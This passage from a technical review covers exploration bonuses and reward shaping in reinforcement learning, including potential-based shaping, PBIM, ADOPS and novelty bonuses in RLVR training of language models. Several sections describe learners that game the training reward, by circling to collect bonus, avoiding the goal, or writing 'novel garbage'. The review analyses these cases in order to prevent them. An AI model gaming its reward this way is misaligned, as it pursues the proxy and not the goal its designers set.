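With the plain bonus, circling has a higher total than leaving, so the best policy for the training reward never leaves and earns no true reward. With the potential, a lap earns 0.9 + 0.9·0.8 − 0.81·2 = 0, and leaving has a total of 4.05, which equals its true value.

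The bonus can still speed up learning because it arrives earlier than the true reward. Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value V* as the potential when the designer knows it. In the loop, V* is 4.05 in A, 4.5 in B and 5 in C. The reward plus bonus is then 0 for every correct move and about −1.36 for going from C back to A, so the learner only has to look one step ahead. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping with a potential is equivalent to starting the learner's value estimates at that potential, so experience eventually overrides a poorly chosen potential.

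Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus depends only on the state, action and next state and does not have this form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a bonus can still be useful without coming from a potential. For example, a bonus equal to the true reward doubles every policy's value, so the policies keep the same ranking. The converse applies when the designer fixes the bonus without knowing the task.

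### The end of an episode

If an episode stops after N steps, the term γ^N φ(s_N) remains, and the learner can influence it by choosing which state to end in. Suppose leaving the loop is worth only 1, so its true value from A is 0.81, and a time limit ends every episode after five steps. A circling learner then ends in C and keeps a bonus of 0.9⁵·2, or about 1.18, so circling is again the better policy under the training reward.

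In 2017, Marek Grześ proposed fixing this by setting the potential to zero at the last step, wherever the learner is. The bonus for the final move from B to C then changes from 0.8 to −1, and the total bonus for circling is zero. This works even if episodes have different lengths.

### Why novelty bonuses do not fit

The 1999 theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state. With a count bonus of 1/√N, the same move gives a bonus of 1 the first time and 0.5 the fourth time. An RND bonus depends on everything the predictor has trained on, so neither bonus is a fixed function of the current and next state. Both bonuses are also never negative, so a learner that walks in a circle keeps every bonus it collects.

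Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential can change over time without changing the best policy, which removes part of the difficulty. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any bonus based on single moves into a potential. Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this conversion can fail to preserve the best policy after the first action of an episode. Their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), reduces the bonus to zero during training, like the schedules in the previous section.

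### Potentials over the whole training history

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) lets the potential φ depend on the history h, which contains every state, action and reward since training began. The bonus is γφ(h′) − φ(h), where h′ is the history one step later. For example, φ(h) could be the number of different states visited so far. Gathered information then counts as progress, as being near the goal does in ordinary shaping.

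Their first theorem treats learning as a decision process where the choice is between learning algorithms. It shows that a bonus derived from a potential over histories never changes which algorithm earns the most on average over a given range of tasks. They tested this on two-option bandits with payoff probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and ten tries per task. An outer training process adjusted the learner from task to task. When the potential was the number of times the learner had chosen whichever option paid off first, training reached the best strategy sooner. When that number was itself the bonus, the learner stuck with that option even if it was the worse one.

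This result concerns reward earned during learning. Lidayan and colleagues prove a second result, Theorem 4.3, about the policy that comes out of training. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, then for any ε above zero there is a point in training after which every policy that maximises the augmented reward has a true value within ε of the best.

The proof compares two policies over the next episode of N steps, starting from the same history h. Each one's training total is

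J − φ(h) + γ^N · (expected potential at the end of the episode)

Since φ(h) is the same for both policies, the bonus can favour one only if it ends with a higher potential. The potential never falls, so the best policy ends with at least φ(h). The potential also has an upper limit, so it converges, and from some point on each of the learner's episodes raises it by less than ε. After that, the bonus gives the learner's policy an advantage of less than ε over the best one.

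The theorem guarantees that this happens *eventually* but gives no formula for when. If the potential is the number of states visited so far and there are 100 states in total, at most 100 episodes can raise it, but these can come at any time, even after 10,000 episodes without a new state.

The proof also shows that an exact maximiser loses at most the amount by which the potential can still rise, which the designer can calculate if they know the potential's upper limit. If each visited state adds one unit of potential and 97 of the 100 states have been visited, the loss is at most 3. If the potential is multiplied by ten, the theorem still holds but the bound becomes 30, so a large bonus may distort the policy for longer.

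The proof also requires all episodes to have the same length. Once the potential φ stops rising, the bonus at each step is −(1 − γ)φ, which is −1 for a potential of 100 and γ = 0.99. A learner could avoid these penalties by ending the episode early. Lidayan and colleagues therefore add up the penalties for the missing steps and apply the total at the episode's last step.

### A hundred levers

In one experiment, the learner chooses among 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. There is a single state and the task never ends. The potential is the number of different levers tried so far, and γ is 0.9. After the learner has tried k different levers, a new one gives a bonus of 0.9(k + 1) − k and an old one gives 0.9k − k, so the bonus for a new lever is always 0.9 higher.

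The learner loses this gain later, because each additional lever lowers all later bonuses by 0.1, and with discounting these reductions add up to 0.9. A learner that foresaw them would have no reason to prefer new levers. DQN, the method in the experiment, responded to the immediate gain. Over 32 runs it tried more levers on average than it did with ε-greedy exploration alone, and it still settled on the lever that gave the reward.

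Lidayan and colleagues also tried a bonus of ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls, which measures how evenly the learner spread them. That learner kept switching between the right lever and others, because switching can earn more once the bonus is included. Always pulling the right lever earns 10 per step and no bonus. Cycling through ten levers, including the right one, earns an average of 1 per step in true reward plus about 23 in bonus, using natural logarithms.

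### Mountain Car

The second experiment used Mountain Car, in which a weak car starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth to build enough speed to reach a flag on the hill. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO with three bonuses based on displacement, the car's horizontal distance from the bottom of the valley. They ran each version ten times.

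A plain bonus of four times the displacement got the car further up the slopes early in training, but the car then learned to avoid the flag. Any step with a displacement above 0.25 earned a bonus larger than the step's penalty, and reaching the flag would have stopped the bonuses. Ordinary shaping with displacement as the potential prevented this but did not speed up learning. Lidayan and colleagues suspect that the penalties for rolling back down, which the car has to do to gain speed, cancelled the incentive to climb.

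The third version used the greatest displacement so far in training as the potential. Rolling back does not lower this record, so the car is not penalized for it. The record can only rise and is bounded by the width of the track, so Theorem 4.3 applies. To keep one lucky swing from using up the bonus at once, the potential moved only halfway towards the new record at each step. With this bonus, the car learned to reach the flag sooner than it did without a bonus, and it did not learn to avoid the flag.

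Many novelty bonuses have no such record, because prediction errors and policy entropy go up and down. For curiosity, Lidayan and colleagues suggest adding two potentials. The first is the error of a predictor that stays fixed during the episode, which is an ordinary potential over states. The second is the dynamics model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of moves, which is a potential over histories. In an eight-state version of the noisy-TV problem, plain curiosity kept the learner at the television, while the converted bonus helped it reach the reward sooner than it did with no bonus. But the designers had set the fixed predictor's errors by hand and made them larger in the states nearer the reward, so the potential already guided the learner toward the reward.

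### Taking the bonus back at the end

Potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM, converts an existing bonus without requiring the designer to find a potential. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, pay the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then take all of it back. If bₙ is the bonus at step n and the steps run from 0 to N − 1, the last step pays

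b′_{N−1} = −( b₀/γ^(N−1) + b₁/γ^(N−2) + … + b_{N−2}/γ )

Dividing each bonus by a power of γ offsets the discounting. If a three-step episode gives a bonus of 1 at each of the first two steps and γ is 0.9, the reward at the last step is reduced by 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35. Multiplied by the last step's discount factor of 0.81, this is 1.9, which equals the discounted value of the two bonuses, 1 + 0.9.

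The total is therefore zero in every episode. Partway through an episode, the remaining sum is the negative of the bonuses already received, which no later action can change. Forbes and colleagues prove that the set of best policies stays the same as long as no bonus depends on the learner's later actions. Counts, ICM and RND meet this condition, but empowerment does not, because it rewards the learner for how much its future actions can affect its surroundings.

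The large penalty at the end can teach the learner that late states are bad, even though these are often near the goal. A normalised version first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that both the bonuses and the final penalty average about zero.

Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM on DoorKey-8x8, with a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a position within an episode. In the strongest setting, α was 0.025 and γ was 0.995. Waiting one step then reduced the discounted value of the goal's reward of 1 by at most 0.005, but a second visit to a square earned a bonus of 0.0125, so the agent could gain by wasting time. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal after training converged, and the number of training steps needed to converge.

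| α and γ | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | PBIM, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 0.99 | 35.9 after 2.95 million | 37.3 after 1.46 million | 36.4 after 1.67 million |
| 0.02 and 0.995 | Not solved | 60.5 after 2.88 million | 51.8 after 1.67 million |
| 0.025 and 0.995 | Not solved | 62.0 after 6.07 million | 51.2 after 1.26 million |

PBIM helped most where the ordinary bonus distorted the policy most. Without normalisation, PBIM failed in the two harder settings. The reported spread comes from 16 parallel copies of the environment, so it does not measure how much separate training runs would differ.

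They also tested RND in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. To keep the bonus from fading to zero too quickly, they made the predictor learn slowly and multiplied its error by 1,000. Over ten runs, learners with plain RND or unnormalised PBIM did not learn to reach the goal, while those with normalised PBIM matched the learner without a bonus.

### Generalized reward matching

Generalized reward matching, or GRM, lets the designer choose when to take each bonus back. Forbes and colleagues define the new bonus at step t as

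b′ₜ = bₜ − Σ m(t,i) · bᵢ / γ^(t−i)

where the sum runs over the steps i up to t, and m(t,i) is the share of step i's bonus that the learner repays at step t. For each bonus the shares must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and no repayment may come before the bonus itself. Under these rules, and the same condition on later actions, the best policies stay the same. PBIM is the case in which all repayments fall on the last step. Repaying everything immediately leaves no bonus at all.

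Between these extremes, the designer can set a fixed delay. With a delay of one step, the learner receives bₜ − bₜ₋₁/γ, so it gains only when novelty rises from one step to the next. Forbes and colleagues proved that GRM can reproduce every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policies. In DoorKey and the cliff grid, some versions of GRM did better than both PBIM and the original bonus. But in the MiniGrid comparison described earlier, agents with rewritten bonuses differed from the baseline about as much as agents with ordinary bonuses.

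### Correcting only harmful bonuses

Both methods had problems on Montezuma's Revenge. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with RND, using a discount factor of 0.99 for the bonus and episodes of up to 4,500 steps. To cancel a bonus given at the start of a 4,500-step episode, PBIM has to subtract more than 10¹⁹ times that bonus at the end. These penalties ruined training almost immediately, and the agent learned to stand still and never scored a point.

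Their alternative, ADOPS, leaves a bonus alone unless it would change the order of the actions. It needs separate estimates for the true reward and the bonus. Let Vʳ and Vᵇ be the current policy's expected true reward and expected bonus from state s, and let Qʳ be its expected true reward if it takes action a first. ADOPS computes

g = Vʳ − Qʳ + Vᵇ − γVᵇ(s′) − b

and adds a correction to the bonus b:

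- min(0, g − ε) if Qʳ is below Vʳ
- max(0, g) otherwise

where ε is a tiny positive number. An action that is worse than the policy's average in true reward then stays worse once the bonus counts, and an action that is at least as good stays at least as good.

Suppose Vʳ is 1.0 and Vᵇ is 0.2, for a total of 1.2. An action with a Qʳ of 0.8 earns a bonus of 0.5 now and leads to bonuses worth 0.1 later. Its total is 1.4, which exceeds 1.2, so the bonus makes a bad action look good. Since g is −0.2, ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus to just under 0.3 and the total to just under 1.2. If the immediate bonus had been 0.2, the total would have been 1.1 and ADOPS would have left the bonus unchanged.

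Policies can therefore collect different total bonuses, which PBIM and GRM do not allow. ADOPS also works in tasks without episodes and with bonuses that depend on later actions. The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policies assumes exact values and a training method that never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. In practice, the values come from neural networks, which are least accurate early in training. A variant called ADOPES therefore starts with the ordinary bonus and gradually adds the correction.

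On Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS and ADOPES ended with higher average scores than PBIM, GRM and PIES. GRM did significantly worse than plain RND, even with the best delay tried, which was one step. PIES did well at first, but its score dropped as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. Only ADOPES beat plain RND by a statistically significant margin, with p = 0.038 over 20 runs each.

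That advantage comes from one game and is modest evidence. Forbes and colleagues took RND's bonus weight from earlier work without tuning it, and infer from PIES's early success that a lower weight would have been better. ADOPES did learn faster with half the weight. Part of the difference from plain RND may therefore come from a smaller effective bonus.

### Should the bonus be cancelled when the episode ends?

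Lidayan and colleagues argue that if the bonus represents the value of information, PBIM should not take it back at the end of the episode, because the learner keeps what it has learned and can use it in the next episode. Their own potentials carry over from one episode to the next.

An uncancelled bonus can favour the wrong policy because it depends on how the episode went, which is the argument for cancelling it. Forbes and colleagues guarantee that the best policy stays the same from the first episode, for almost any bonus. Lidayan and colleagues guarantee this only eventually, and only for potentials that are bounded and never decrease.

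The disagreement is largely about which policy matters. A learner benefits from information during training, but a deployed policy does not, so a training reward meant to pick out the deployed policy should not include a bonus for gathering it. Lidayan and colleagues themselves set the potential to zero after the last pull in their bandit experiment, because the learner had no further use for what it knew.

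Cancelling the bonus has another drawback, which Forbes and colleagues acknowledge. PBIM encourages exploration only until the agent learns about the penalty at the end that cancels the bonus. In the easiest DoorKey setting, PBIM converged more slowly than the ordinary bonus, and they suggest that the agent may have learned to ignore the bonus before it solved the task.

The better the learner plans, the less a fully repaid bonus makes it explore. In the extreme case, a learner in the 20-step chain plans for the repayment as well as for the bonus at step 15. The two cancel, so moving onward from the first state is worth nothing again.

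### What the guarantee leaves open

These theorems all concern the policy that maximises the training reward, but a real run may stop well short of it. Even when the error term is zero, the earlier bound for imperfect optimisation allows a loss of u, the amount by which training misses the highest achievable total. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained with PBIM scored zero, even though PBIM left the best policy unchanged.

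Rewriting the bonus can also make u larger. A neutralised bonus has no error term, but if it leaves the agent exploring too little to find the reward, the agent can lose the whole value of the task. That loss is far larger than the small distortion from an ordinary bonus that does lead the agent to the reward.

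## Using exploration bonuses when training language models

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model after training it on a huge body of text. The starting policy is already capable, so an exploration bonus can damage existing skills. The training reward often measures only one narrow skill and therefore does not reflect damage to others.

### Training on checkable answers

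*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same next state, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response.

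In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes that reward. It checks the model's final answer to a maths question against the known answer, or runs tests on the model's code, and gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.

The most common training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an advantage,

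A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A popular variant, DAPO, keeps sampling until it has groups with both correct and wrong responses. It also lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

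### pass@k and the loss of variety

Users can often ask a model for several answers and check them all. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct, averaged over problems. If c of n sampled responses are correct, the standard estimate for one problem is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With 4 correct responses out of 16, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 495/1,820, or about 0.73.

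A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every k. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% but a pass@16 of 99.7%. RLVR tends to push models towards the first pattern. It raises pass@1, but at large k the trained model often scores below the model it started from.

One cause is that GRPO gives every correct response the same advantage. If six correct responses use one method and one uses another, the common method receives six times as much credit in total. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) show in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* that this moves probability from the rarer method to the common one.

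The loss of variety also spreads from one question to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared a model during RLVR with the same model before RLVR, giving both the same number of attempts at the training questions. The model in training solved questions faster at first but had solved fewer by the end. It also gave fewer distinct answers to questions it had not yet solved. GRPO makes no direct update on such questions, because every reward is zero, so the narrowing must have come from training on the others.

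### What the checked reward misses

An exploration bonus is an obvious remedy, but the earlier bound on the harm it does assumed that r was everything the designer wanted. A checker for maths answers measures much less than the designer wants. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) point out in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high reward for maths.

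The bound needs one more term. Let J(π) be the value of policy π on everything the designer cares about, and let E(π) be the amount by which the training reward overstates it. Training now maximises J + E + B, and the same two lines of algebra give

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [B(π̂) − B(π*)] + [E(π̂) − E(π*)]

If the designer cares equally about maths and general knowledge but rewards only maths, the second bracket is the general knowledge that π̂ lacks compared with π*. A policy that gains one point in maths and loses four in general knowledge then looks like an improvement throughout training.

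Rewriting the bonus to be neutral, as in potential-based shaping, removes only the first bracket. The second remains even without a bonus, and Jin and colleagues found that training with plain GRPO on maths lowered scores in other subjects for two of three models. A bonus can make this worse by pushing the model further from where it started. Many developers add a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and a reference model, usually the starting point. This limits overall drift but doesn't check whether any particular skill has been preserved.

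### What counts as new

A model can write an astronomical number of different responses, so the designer has to decide which differences matter. Song and colleagues count only final answers. Even with many samples, their models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, few enough for a table of counts. The bonus is

b = min(1, 1/√N(x,a))

where N(x,a) is the number of times the model has given answer a to question x. To prevent the model from gaming the bonus, they exclude the tokens of the final answer from the update, so only the reasoning before it changes.

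With this bonus, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters solved more training questions, but their scores on new questions did not improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus rewarded too many repeats of wrong answers. Unlike a bandit with random payoffs, a maths checker always grades a given answer the same way, so one trial is enough to show that the answer is wrong. Yet the fourth trial of that answer still earns a bonus of 0.5.

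The more successful version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer the model has given fewer than four times and negative for one it has given more than four times. A group in which every response is correct gets no bonus, because training would otherwise lower the probability of correct answers that the model has given often. On competition maths, over three runs, this version beat GRPO at nearly every k from 1 to 32.

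Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected update, so it doesn't change which policy is best for the training reward. The improvement therefore presumably comes from small-sample effects or from exempting groups that are entirely correct.

Counting answers can't distinguish two responses that reach the same answer in different ways. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) compares responses by the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads the text. The method averages the last layer's states over a response and compresses the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. Its elliptical bonus is hᵀΣ⁻¹h, the same quantity PC-PG uses, except that Σ covers only the responses in the group.

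Suppose eight responses have vectors of length 1. Seven of the vectors are identical, the eighth is at right angles to them, and the identity matrix in Σ is multiplied by 1. Then Σ has entries of 8 and 2 along the two directions, so each of the seven common responses gets a bonus of 1/8 and the unusual one gets 1/2. Tuyls and colleagues recompute Σ from scratch for each batch, so a response counts as new if it differs from the others in its group, even if the model wrote the same thing in an earlier batch. As a result, the bonus doesn't shrink over training the way a bonus based on visit counts does.

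Tuyls and colleagues also used the measure without training. The model writes a large pool of responses, and the algorithm picks a varied few to check. This can't distort the policy, because the model doesn't change. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the method roughly halved the number of checks needed to find a correct answer on four tasks. Generating the pool takes computation, so the method is useful mainly where checking takes a lot of time or money. It could give worse results with very weak models, and it failed with high-temperature sampling, which makes a model's choices more random. They suspect that incoherent responses look new in the hidden states without being more likely to be right.

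In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) use a separate small model to turn each response into a vector. The bonus is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the new response and the recent responses stored in memory. When they tried other measures in the same system, average pass@1 was 52.0% with these vectors, 51.0% with a count of four-word sequences and 49.4% with a bonus for responses to which the model itself assigned low probability. The pass@16 scores differed more, at 73.2%, 68.2% and 67.9% respectively. Counting word sequences rewards paraphrases, which add little when a user samples many answers.

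### Whether wrong answers earn the bonus

A bonus for all responses, right or wrong, can guide the model on questions it has never solved, but it can also reward nonsense. Punjwani and Goldblum found that training became unstable when they gave a novelty bonus to every response, because the model could increase its reward by writing "novel garbage".

An entropy bonus has a similar weakness. Jin and colleagues split a model's total randomness into three parts: uncertainty about whether it will succeed, variety among its correct responses, and variety among its wrong ones. An ordinary entropy bonus rewards all three, so a model can increase its reward by making its wrong responses more varied.

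Hu et al. and Punjwani and Goldblum therefore give the bonus only to correct responses. Punjwani and Goldblum give a correct response +1 plus λ times its novelty, give a wrong one −1, and subtract up to 1 for excessive length. Every correct response then has a higher reward than any wrong one, whatever the weight λ.

That ordering still doesn't guarantee the most accurate policy. Suppose a familiar method is always correct and has a novelty of 0, while a new one is correct 85% of the time and has a novelty of 1. With λ = 0.5, the familiar method earns 1 on average and the new one earns 0.85 · 1.5 − 0.15, or 1.125. Training would favour the new method even though it is 15 percentage points less accurate. The familiar method would earn more only if the new one's accuracy fell below 80%.

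The restriction also leaves the model with no signal when every response in a group is wrong. ExTra handles this case with a second mechanism, which cuts the failed responses into partial solutions, picks the one the model wrote with the least uncertainty, and has the model continue from there in a later batch. In a test with 600 partial solutions to 22 problems, uncertainty correlated only weakly with a continuation's success (−0.23), but it was the best of 21 predictors tried.

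Jin and colleagues' method, ExPPO, scales each advantage according to how unlikely the model found the response compared with the rest of its group, instead of adding a separate bonus. If a quarter of the group is correct, a correct response starts with an advantage of 1.73. With a weight of 0.5, a fairly rare correct response might rise to 2.25 and a common one fall to 1.62. The method also reduces the penalties for rare mistakes and increases those for common ones. It then rescales the group to keep the total size of the advantages about the same. No advantage changes sign, so a wrong answer can't get a positive advantage by being unusual.

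### Before or after normalisation

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it matters whether the designer adds the bonus before or after that step. Suppose all eight responses in the group with seven similar responses and one unusual one are correct. If the bonus is added to the reward before normalisation, the unusual response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. These numbers are the same whether the bonus weight is 1 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Even a tiny bonus can therefore make the model markedly less likely to repeat seven correct solutions.

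If all eight responses are wrong, the same calculation gives the unusual wrong answer an advantage of 2.65. That could help the model find a first correct answer, or teach it to write nonsense. DAPO prevents both outcomes if it discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

Hu and colleagues add the bonus after normalisation, so normalisation doesn't rescale it. If every response in a group earns the same reward, each advantage is then zero plus a small bonus. In a group with both correct and wrong responses, a weight of γ after normalisation has the same effect as a weight of γ times the standard deviation of the rewards before it. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so a weight of 1 after normalisation corresponds to at most 0.5 in units of reward.

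They argue for this order mathematically, but their ablations do not compare adding the bonus before normalisation with adding it after. Tuyls and colleagues added their bonus before normalisation, for both correct and wrong responses, and still got good results.

### Studies in which the bonus helps

With the hidden-state bonus, a 7-billion-parameter model needed 80 samples per question on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, to match the GRPO model's score with 256. Across the three maths benchmarks that Tuyls and colleagues used, the bonus reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 3.2 to 13.4. With many samples per question, GRPO scored below the original model, while training with the bonus preserved or improved on the original model's score. With few samples, the bonus caused a small reduction in score, so a user who takes only one answer may be slightly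 worse off.

ExTra improved both measures. On Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, average results over six maths benchmarks were as follows.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| Partial solutions only | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| Both (ExTra) | 52.0 | 73.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the bonus. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, ExTra's advantage over GRPO was smaller, at 1.0 point for pass@1 and 2.6 for pass@16. The largest single gain on Qwen3-1.7B was 20 points of pass@16 on the 2024 AIME, or six more questions out of 30.

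The results depended heavily on the weight. With both mechanisms running, Hu and colleagues got a pass@1 of 48.0% at a weight of 0, 48.2% at 0.5, 52.0% at 1 and 41.6% at 5, which was worse than with GRPO alone. Some of the 3.8-point gain between 0.5 and 1 may be chance, since the gain from 0 to 0.5 was only 0.2 points.

Jin and colleagues trained three models with ExPPO, GRPO, and GRPO with an entropy bonus. For all three models, ExPPO did best on both maths and other subjects, which included graduate-level science, general knowledge and safety. On the other subjects, two of the models fell below their starting scores with both versions of GRPO, while all three rose above their starting scores at some point in training with ExPPO. Encouraging rare responses therefore doesn't have to weaken a model's other skills.

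However, the other subjects were measured by pass@4, which can reward guessing. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four tries, whereas one that always repeats the same wrong answer scores zero. Part of ExPPO's advantage outside maths may come from more varied guesses rather than better-preserved knowledge.

### Exploration-Distillation

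Punjwani and Goldblum avoid applying the bonus to the model they intend to deploy. Their method, Exploration-Distillation, trains an explorer and a student, like earlier methods with separate exploration and task policies. Here the two are separate copies of a language model, and the student learns from the explorer only through selected text.

1. The explorer starts from the base model and trains with DAPO on correctness plus the novelty bonus. The bonus is an RND prediction error computed on hidden states from three layers, and its weight is usually 0.5.
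2. A filter keeps responses that have the right final answer, finish within a length limit and don't get stuck repeating themselves. For each problem it keeps only the shortest, up to 500 responses in total.
3. The student also starts from the base model. It first learns to imitate the selected responses, then trains with DAPO on correctness alone.

In the multi-round version, each student becomes the starting point for the next round's explorers and student. Every round uses new problems, several explorers can run in parallel, and the bonus weight falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds.

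Every method had a budget of 300 updates with 64 responses per update, or 19,200 responses in total. Exploration-Distillation used 200 updates for explorers and 100 for students. The count excludes the short imitation stage. In one comparison run, DAPO had four times the budget. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@64 over five maths benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
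|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.42 / 73.82 | 61.06 / 79.86 | 27.95 / 56.50 |
| DAPO | 45.63 / 74.64 | 62.58 / 81.14 | 29.63 / 60.12 |
| DAPO, four times the updates | 47.28 / 76.24 | 63.64 / 82.82 | 30.90 / 62.36 |
| DAPO with the bonus added | 45.08 / 74.43 | 62.20 / 80.82 | 29.21 / 59.22 |
| One round | 48.93 / 77.83 | 64.69 / 84.50 | 32.16 / 64.59 |
| Several rounds | 51.81 / 83.04 | 66.50 / 87.63 | 34.76 / 72.56 |

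According to these figures, adding the bonus directly lowers pass@1 by about half a point, and one round of the new method outperforms DAPO run with four times the budget.

Two rows of the table have a pattern that separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce. For all three models and all seven values of k in the full table, the score for DAPO with the bonus is three quarters of the way from the base model's score to DAPO's, to within about 0.01 points. On Qwen3-1.7B, for example, three quarters of the way from 43.42 to 45.63 is 45.08. The score for the longer DAPO run is always midway between the scores for DAPO and one round of the new method. Until someone explains this pattern, neither row is good evidence of what a directly added bonus or a longer run would do. Punjwani and Goldblum say they have released their code and checkpoints, so others can repeat the comparison.

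Punjwani and Goldblum also tested general knowledge, logical reasoning and the ability to follow instructions. DAPO with the bonus fell below the base model on these tests even though its maths had improved, while the student in Exploration-Distillation did not. The extra term in the bound allows for this kind of hidden damage. They call the drops modest, and only speculate that longer training would make them larger. They trained without a KL penalty, the usual safeguard, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the damage it would have prevented.

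The stages seem to depend on each other. On the 2024 AIME with Qwen3-1.7B, the full method scored 52.76% and DAPO scored 50.05%. The method scored 49.79% without the filter and 49.84% without the final training on correctness. Replacing RND with the elliptical bonus or with a measure of distance to recent responses lowered the average over five benchmarks by at most 1.6 points.

These tests don't show how much the novelty bonus itself contributes. Imitating short correct solutions and then resuming training might help even if the explorer had no bonus, and the stage ablations don't include that case. Over half of the one-round gain on Qwen3-1.7B comes from one benchmark, the 2026 AIME.

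The filter also doesn't fully isolate the student from the bonus's effects. At a bonus weight of 2, the explorer gave 23.6 distinct answers per AIME problem, but its student gave only 7.9, fewer than the 8.5 from ordinary DAPO. The filter removes wrong answers, but it can keep correct solutions that are poor examples to learn from.

The evidence comes from one preprint and covers only models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained only on maths. The earlier theory supports keeping the bonus out of the deployed model, even if the results in the table fail to replicate. How much a language model gains from this is still uncertain.

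### Why the studies disagree

Hu and colleagues found that a directly added bonus helped Qwen3-1.7B, while Punjwani and Goldblum report that it slightly hurt the same model. Both studies rewarded only correct responses and neither used a KL penalty, but other conditions differed. Hu and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens during training, an eighth of Punjwani and Goldblum's limit. Their model with the novelty bonus alone solved 31.7% of the 2024 AIME, whereas Punjwani and Goldblum's GRPO baseline solved 47.8%. A bonus may help more when the model has more room to improve.

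The studies also measured different things. Hu and colleagues, Tuyls and colleagues, and Song and colleagues evaluated their trained reasoning models on maths, so they could have missed damage to other skills. A designer who adds a bonus directly should test the model before and after training on skills that the reward doesn't cover, and run the same tests on a model trained without the bonus. Without that comparison, forgetting caused by RLVR itself could look like an effect of the bonus.

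### Objectives that need no bonus

A designer who wants a high pass@k can train for it directly. A correct response then gets credit equal to the probability that the other k − 1 responses all fail. In a group of eight, the credit is 0.5⁷, or 0.008, for a question the model solves half the time, and 0.95⁷, or 0.70, for one it solves 5% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on hard questions without any measure of novelty.

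In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise in this method by subtracting a baseline that leaves the expected update unchanged. Their version improved average pass@256 over an earlier method for the same objective by 5.2% on one model and 2.4% on another. The objective has no bonus, so it avoids the error a bonus would add. But the designer must choose k to match how people will use the model, because a policy with the best pass@256 may be a poor choice for someone who asks for only one answer.

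In *LAD*, Li and Li (2026) train the model to spread its probability over responses according to their advantages, whereas GRPO tends to concentrate it on the best ones. Their method averaged 40.1% accuracy on six maths benchmarks, compared with 37.3% for GRPO and 38.5% for the best of three entropy-control methods.

### Optimism when people supply the reward

No program can check whether a response is helpful or polite. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The language model then trains to maximise

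expected r − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets how costly it is to move away from it. In the online form of the method, the updated model writes new pairs for people to compare, and the cycle repeats.

Exploration matters because people can judge only what the model writes. If it almost never writes the best kind of response, comparisons will rarely show how good that kind is. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) cites a result that relying on the model's own randomness to explore can require a number of samples exponential in 1/β.

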